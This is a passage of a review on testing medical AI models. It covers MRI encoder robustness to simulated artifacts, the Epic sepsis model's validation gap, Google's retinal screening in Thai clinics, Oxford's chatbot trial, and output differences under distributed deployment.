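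### Brain scans with simulated faults

The most encouraging result comes from brain MRI. In *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026) used scans of 95 patients with brain tumours from six centres in Nigeria. They added seven kinds of fault, each at five settings, to four types of scan from each patient, producing 13,300 altered scans. The faults included noise, blur, uneven brightness and "ghosts", which are faint displaced copies of the head.

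The researchers did not test a diagnosis. They measured whether five frozen encoders still arranged the patients in the same way after the change. If X and Y hold the embeddings of the original and altered scans, with each feature's average subtracted, their measure is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the relative positions of the patients have not changed, apart from a rotation or a uniform change of scale. Values near 0 mean that the original arrangement has been lost.

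3DINO was the most stable encoder and BrainIAC the least, with BrainFM, NeuroVFM and Neuro-SimCLR in between. In Luu and Tuchinov's study of 17 real datasets, 3DINO, BrainFM and BrainIAC ranked in the same order at identifying the MRI sequence in a new dataset.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because three models would fall into the same order by chance one time in six. When Luu and Tuchinov used the embeddings to predict patients' sex, 3DINO and BrainFM tied at 0.65. They also followed Mielcarz and colleagues in which features they extracted from the three encoders and how they scaled image brightness. Scaling affects how well features transfer, so the two studies are not fully independent.

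Luu and Tuchinov also cite a study in which Navarro-González and colleagues scanned the same 20 people on eight machines and found that BrainIAC's features were not reliable across them. BrainIAC therefore did badly with simulated faults, new datasets and different scanners, which is some evidence that simulations can identify a very fragile encoder. The evidence that they can rank the other encoders is weaker.

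CKA can also miss failures that matter in practice. Suppose an encoder gives three patients the values 1, 2 and 3, and a classifier flags anyone above 2.5. If a new scanner adds 10 to every value, the differences between patients stay the same and CKA stays at 1, but the classifier now flags all three.

Mielcarz and colleagues also ran the altered scans through TumorSynth, a separate program that outlines tumours and normal tissue. Ghosting changed TumorSynth's outlines the most. The overlap between outlines of the original and altered scans was 0.79 at the mildest setting and 0.69 at the most severe. Yet ghosting had little effect on the embeddings of 3DINO, NeuroVFM or Neuro-SimCLR. Bursts of radio interference strongly altered several encoders' embeddings but disrupted the outlines only moderately. An encoder's stability alone may therefore be misleading, so evaluators need to test the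 whole system on its intended task.

### Earlier evidence from photographs

The best evidence against relying on simulated changes comes from the older study of everyday photographs by Taori and colleagues, mentioned earlier. They found that robustness to altered photographs was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts. The alterations included 38 kinds of corruption, changes of artistic style and adversarial attacks. The seven natural shifts included new photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

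Models trained to resist adversarial attacks were a partial exception. In two of the natural shifts, a model had to give the right answer for every one of several nearly identical video frames. These models did better on them than their ordinary accuracy predicted, by an average of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on the other. The differences between frames were small, like the changes the models had trained on. But training against attacks also lowered their ordinary accuracy. On the most difficult frames, they were less accurate than models with the same network design trained without attacks, by an average of 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second.

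Perturbation tests seem to work best when the real change is small and closely resembles the simulated one. A new MRI scanner may mostly change noise and brightness, which software can imitate fairly well, but a new hospital may also have different patients, diseases and labelling rules, which no change to the pixels can reproduce. The tests might therefore predict failures better for medical images than for photographs when only the equipment changes, but no study has included enough models to test this.

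### A direct comparison of simulated and real changes

Researchers could test this on tissue slides, because a laboratory can prepare the same tissue more than once. They would train classifiers at one hospital and compare them on four sets of slides.

| Slides | Patients | Stain and scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Original | First hospital | First hospital's |
| Simulated | First hospital | Software imitates the second hospital's |
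| Prepared again | First hospital | Second hospital's laboratory stains and scans neighbouring sections of the same tissue |
| New | Second hospital | Second hospital's |

For each model, the researchers would calculate how much accuracy it loses on each of the last three sets. Comparing the losses on the simulated and re-prepared slides would show how well the software imitates the second laboratory. Any further loss on the new slides would come from differences in patients, labels or how the hospital first handled the tissue. They would repeat this with several hospitals and finalize the simulations before scoring any model on the real changes.

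They would need about 30 models, many more than the brain-MRI comparison had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rank correlation of 0.5 between simulated and real losses. They should also split the original slides in half, using one half to calculate the simulated loss and the other the real loss. Otherwise, a model that happened to score too high on the original slides would appear to lose more in both comparisons, which would exaggerate the correlation.

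A perturbation test should also predict failures better than simpler methods, such as ranking models by their accuracy on familiar data or by their average confidence on unlabelled images from the new hospital. Luu and Tuchinov found that average confidence ranked 11 sets of brain-MRI features in nearly the same order as their real accuracy did (rank correlation 0.91), but it barely helped predict which new datasets a given set of features would fail on.

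Similar studies are possible with other data. For proteins, researchers could use structures of the same molecule that two laboratories determined independently. For clinical notes, they could compare how models respond to invented errors with how they respond to real errors found in hospital audits.

If performance losses on the simulated slides predicted losses on both the re-prepared slides and the slides from another hospital, developers could use simulations to reject weak models before asking hospitals for data. If they predicted losses only on the re-prepared slides, simulations would still help developers choose a model before a laboratory changes its scanner or stain, but would not predict performance with another hospital's patients. If they predicted neither, developers would do better to collect real slides instead.

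## How much of the gap between development and deployment lies in the model?

Testing a model on altered images or slides from another laboratory still tests the model on its own. In a clinic, people decide what to give the model, when to look at its output and what to do next. Researchers disagree about how many failures in use come from this difference. Some treat such failures as another distribution shift, which a better model or a broader test would cover. Others argue that the task changes once a model has users and a workflow, and that no test of the model alone can detect the resulting failures. Adam Mahdi, who led a trial of chatbots at Oxford, takes the second view. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), he says that AI systems need rigorous testing with real users, much as new medicines need clinical trials.

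### Five parts of the gap

Evaluators can test these views by dividing the gap into parts and measuring each one separately.

| What changes | Example | Test that would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Nurses take photographs in a darker room | Run the unchanged model on stored data from the new site |
| Outcome definition or timing | The developer counts billed cases, but the hospital counts patients who meet clinical criteria | Score the same predictions under each definition, then again using only those made before clinicians acted |
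| Threshold or prevalence | The disease is rarer, so more alerts are false | Recalculate sensitivity and false alarms at the local threshold and disease rate |
| Software | The hospital runs the model on two processors instead of one | Give both set-ups the same inputs and compare the outputs case by case |
| Human use | Patients leave out a symptom, or staff ignore alerts | Observe users, and compare their decisions with and without the model |

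As part of local validation, a hospital can measure the first four by using stored records and by running the model without showing clinicians its output. Only human use requires a study in which people act on the output.

### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Epic Systems sells health-record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version was a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of a patient's data. It updated each patient's score every 15 minutes. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

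In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They used 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine from 2018 and 2019, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them (7%). Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the test found 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

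Many of the model's correct alerts added little, because clinicians had failed to give timely antibiotics in only 183 of the cases it flagged. Even if they had acted on every alert immediately, at most another 7% of patients with sepsis would have received timely treatment. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the patients the model missed received timely antibiotics, which leaves nearly 700 who were neither flagged by the model nor treated in time.

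The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference in AUC to how Epic defined its target. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary between hospitals. It also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore learning to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two groups disagreed about what counted as sepsis and when it began.

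The model also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at noon, the order raises the patient's score at 12:15, and the patient meets the clinical criteria at 3:00. An evaluation that includes this score would count it as a warning nearly three hours early, although the doctor already suspected sepsis.

*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that Epic objected to the threshold of 6. The company said this value would suit a rapid-response team that wanted to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases, and it could not have changed the AUC.

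*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, within weeks of its first COVID-19 admission, after nurses complained of too many. The new disease may have shifted the model's inputs. But the paper adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched, so the complaints alone don't show that the model had become less accurate.

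### Separating the causes of the fall

The 2021 study changed the hospital, the patients, the outcome definition and the timing at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the 0.13 to 0.20 fall in AUC. Later studies changed fewer things at a time, but they mostly tested version 2, which Epic released in 2022.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 of the model silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, they scored one set of predictions for 198,494 encounters against three definitions of sepsis.

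| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |

The definition alone therefore changed the AUC by 0.09. Timing could matter more. When Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions made before the first order for a lactic acid test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Keeping only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not reduce the AUC. The lactic acid restriction may also have left a group of patients in which sepsis was more common, which could explain why the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38.

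The model itself also mattered. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared both versions of a proprietary sepsis model on the same 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, using the Sepsis-3 definition for both. Version 1 had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2 had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. At the system where version 1 scored 0.65, version 2 therefore scored at least 0.17 higher. This is strong evidence that a better model can close much of a gap. But each system had fine-tuned version 2 on its own patients, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the new design from that of the local training.

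Version 2 still behaved differently from place to place.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Correct alerts at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The AUC does not account for the cases excluded from the study. Version 2 is unreliable during a patient's first hour unless the laboratory has returned a blood count, so Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. If those patients received no useful warning, an alert that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only 42% of all cases at Michigan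 and 54% at Emory. The difference between the hospitals depends partly on how quickly each one takes and tests blood.

A hospital's rules for alerts can reduce performance further. To spare their staff, many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for a time after each one, so an early false alarm can suppress a later correct alert. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system. They first used the common method of giving each patient one score, which was the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86. When they instead checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62. It fell to 0.53 when they also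 simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one.

The drop to 0.62 is larger than other studies suggest. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 for individual predictions over the same eight hours. Tuttle and colleagues tested a version not trained on local patients, and they averaged separate AUCs for each hour of the stay. Their method excludes any accuracy the model gains from sepsis being more common soon after admission.

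According to these studies, most of the failure at Michigan came from the model and the definition of its target. The AUC of 0.63 did not depend on how people used the model, and a test on stored records was enough to find the problem.

### Google's retinal screening in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for around 4.5 million people with diabetes, which can damage the retina and cause blindness. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, and results could take ten weeks. A Google system detected this damage with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, give a result within ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at eleven clinics.

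MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs nurses took in clinics. Developers had trained it on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones, but the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses thought some of these visits were unnecessary, and they lost time retaking or editing images. The system also had to upload each image, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited her clinic to 10 patients in two hours. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* adds that some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

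An accuracy of 90% can leave out patients who receive no reading. If one patient in five received none and the system was right about 90% of the others, only 72% of patients would leave with a correct result.

The failure began with changed inputs, and developers could have detected it by running the system on unselected photographs from the clinics. That test would have shown how often the system rejected images, but not that a rejection could make a patient miss a day of work or that nurses would start editing images. Refusing to read a poor photograph can be the safe choice, so the harm depended on what the clinic did next. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* reports that specialists began to review the rejected images and that patients no longer received an automatic referral. This reduced the harm without changing the model.

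The system's readings remained accurate in Thailand. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients in the national screening programme between 2018 and 2020 and found an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. Specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so the study does not show how clinics would manage without that supervision.

In another retinal program, users varied widely in how much they agreed with the software. *The Clinical Influence after Implementation of Convolutional Neural Network-Based Software* reports on a hospital department where endocrinologists graded photographs with the software's help. The software had an AUC of 0.90 for individual images, but the endocrinologists' agreement with it, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.17, little better than chance, to 0.65. The software was equally accurate for all of them, so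 its effect on patients must have depended heavily on which doctor was using it. Low agreement could have been appropriate where the software was wrong.

### Members of the public using chatbots

The largest measured gap between a model alone and the same model in use comes from a randomised trial by Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. The 1,298 UK participants had to identify possible conditions and decide what to do, for example call an ambulance or see a family doctor. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

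Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* gives the results.

| | Relevant condition identified | Right course of action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with a chatbot did no better than the control group. Their rate of correctly identifying conditions was at least 60 percentage points lower than that of the models alone. The gap was smaller for choosing a course of action, about 12 points, partly because the models alone did much worse at this task. The models chose correctly only 56% of the time, so users could not be expected to get consistently good advice from them about what to do.

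The University of Oxford describes three causes. Users often did not know which details to give, the models gave very different answers to slightly different questions, and users struggled to separate good advice from bad when an answer contained both. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and saw mistakes by both the users and the models. The second cause is a weakness of the models, and a test with reworded questions could detect it without any users.

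The trial does not show how much of the loss came from each cause. Two experiments could separate them. In the first, researchers would give the models only what the participants had typed and compare the answers with those for the full scenario. In the second, researchers would show participants the model's answer to the full scenario and test whether they could use it. Suppose a model identified the condition in 95% of full scenarios but 70% of participants' descriptions, and participants then identified it in 35% of cases. Poor descriptions would account for 25 percentage points of the loss, and the remaining 35 would arise after the model had answered.

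The trial's participants were acting out scenarios. Real patients know their own symptoms better but may be frightened or in pain. The three models date from 2024, and a newer one that asked good follow-up questions might recover many of the missing details. Scimex reports that simulated conversations failed to predict the problems the trial found, so developers would have to test such an improvement with people.

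### Answers that are wrong for the setting

A person can describe their symptoms fully, understand the answer and still receive bad advice. One cause is contextual errors, a term Zitnik and colleagues use in *Nature Medicine* (February 2026) for answers that are reasonable in general but wrong for the specialty, the place or the patient's means. A model might recommend an MRI scan when the nearest scanner is a day's journey away, choose a drug the patient cannot afford, or give an emergency doctor the list of rare diagnoses that a specialist would want.

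An exam question with one correct answer cannot reveal these errors. An evaluator could instead present the same patient in several settings and have clinicians decide in advance how the answer should change with the setting, as in the drug-interaction test described earlier.

The evaluator should also run each case with and without a description of the setting. If the model fails only when the description is missing, the hospital can fix this by supplying it, perhaps as a list of the drugs and scanners available. If the model is given the description but doesn't use it, the hospital needs a better model. A good model might also respond with a request for the missing information.

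### The same model on different computers

A hospital may run a model on different software from the developer's. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, tested whether this changes the output. They gave ordinary medical questions to HuatuoGPT2-7B, a medical language model, first in a standard set-up and then with DeepSpeed, a program that divides the work between two processors. They kept the model's weights, the questions and the generation settings the same.

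| Questions | Number | Outputs that differed |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, US | 14,369 | 24.9% |
| MedQA, Chinese | 34,253 | 25.8% |
| webMedQA | 16,407 | 45.8% |

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the first 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears too. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Dividing a calculation between processors changes the order of the additions. The effect is usually tiny, but it can change which answer is chosen when two have nearly equal scores. In a written answer, one different word can change everything after it.

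These percentages are not error rates. Wang and colleagues note that a difference does not show which output is clinically correct, and two differently worded answers may give the same advice. Average accuracy would stay the same if as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so evaluators have to compare the outputs case by case. Running the same set-up twice would be a useful control, because the new software could not have caused any differences between those runs.

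Wang and colleagues also searched for small changes to medical images that would make two set-ups disagree, and found them for 21% to 98% of images, depending on the model and software. These figures show that a weakness exists, but they don't measure how often patients would encounter it, because the changes were chosen to cause disagreement. Running the most sensitive layers of each network at higher numerical precision reduced the search's average success rate from 56% to 21%.

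This part of the gap is probably the easiest to measure, because a hospital needs only a few thousand stored inputs and the developer's original outputs, with no new patients or labels.

### How much a better model could recover

The cases don't support a single figure for the model's share of the gap. Epic's software calculates its alerts from existing records, and much of the loss in performance came from the model and its target. Version 2 recovered a good part of that loss. In the Thai clinics and the Oxford trial, much of the loss came from what people gave the system or did with its output, and accurate models were not enough to prevent it.

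People studied these deployments partly because something seemed to be wrong, so these cases probably overstate how often models fail in use. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency-department alert that came close to its target of 80% sensitivity with a false positive rate of about 7.2%. Its sensitivity was 76%, and its false positive rate was below the target. The hospital had previously lost clinicians' cooperation with a tool that raised too many false alarms, so it set this alert's threshold to avoid a repeat.

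The source of a failure also doesn't determine the best remedy. A chatbot could make up for what a user leaves out by asking better questions, and a retinal model that could read darker photographs would need fewer retakes. Conversely, the Thai clinics reduced the harm from a strict model by changing who reviewed the rejected images. People who blame the data or the workflow can therefore each point to remedies that worked or plausibly would.

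Neither Epic's first model nor Google's retinal system was a foundation model, so their figures do not carry over to foundation models, but some of the same mechanisms apply. A foundation model pretrained on health records learns from the codes and orders that clinicians enter, and could also learn to predict what they already suspect. Broad pretraining would not correct a poor definition of sepsis or speed up a clinic's internet connection. How people use the system probably matters more for language models than it did for Epic's or Google's, because the user writes the input and the model can answer almost anything.

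### Measuring every part in one study

A health system could apportion the gap for a sepsis model by making one change at a time:

1. Start with the developer's own test data and definition.
2. Run the model on the hospital's stored records, keeping the developer's definition.
3. Switch to the hospital's definition, and count only scores from before clinicians acted.
4. Apply the hospital's threshold and its rule for muting alerts.
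5. Run the model silently on the hospital's live system.
6. Show the alerts to staff for a random half of patients.

The AUC cannot be the common measure because it doesn't account for the alert threshold or how staff respond. For the first five steps, the researchers could calculate the model's potential benefit, which is the share of patients with sepsis whom it flags in time and whom clinicians would otherwise treat late. This share was 7% at Michigan in 2018–2019. The sixth step measures the actual benefit, which is the difference in timely treatment between patients whose alerts staff could see and patients whose alerts they could not. If the potential benefit were 7 percentage points and the actual benefit 3, the 4-point difference would be due to how staff used the alerts.

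The size of each part of the gap can depend on the order of the steps. For example, a stricter definition might remove many correct alerts at a low threshold but few at a high one. The researchers could rerun the steps that use stored data in several different orders and report the average for each part.

The randomised step would need the most patients. About 66% of Michigan's patients with sepsis received timely antibiotics. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 71%, a trial would need about 2,700 patients with sepsis, or roughly 80,000 encounters at the sepsis rate Wong and colleagues found. Emory's six hospitals recorded 54,420 encounters in two months, so a system of that size could finish the trial in about three months. It would take somewhat longer if it randomised whole wards to keep staff from treating the two groups alike.
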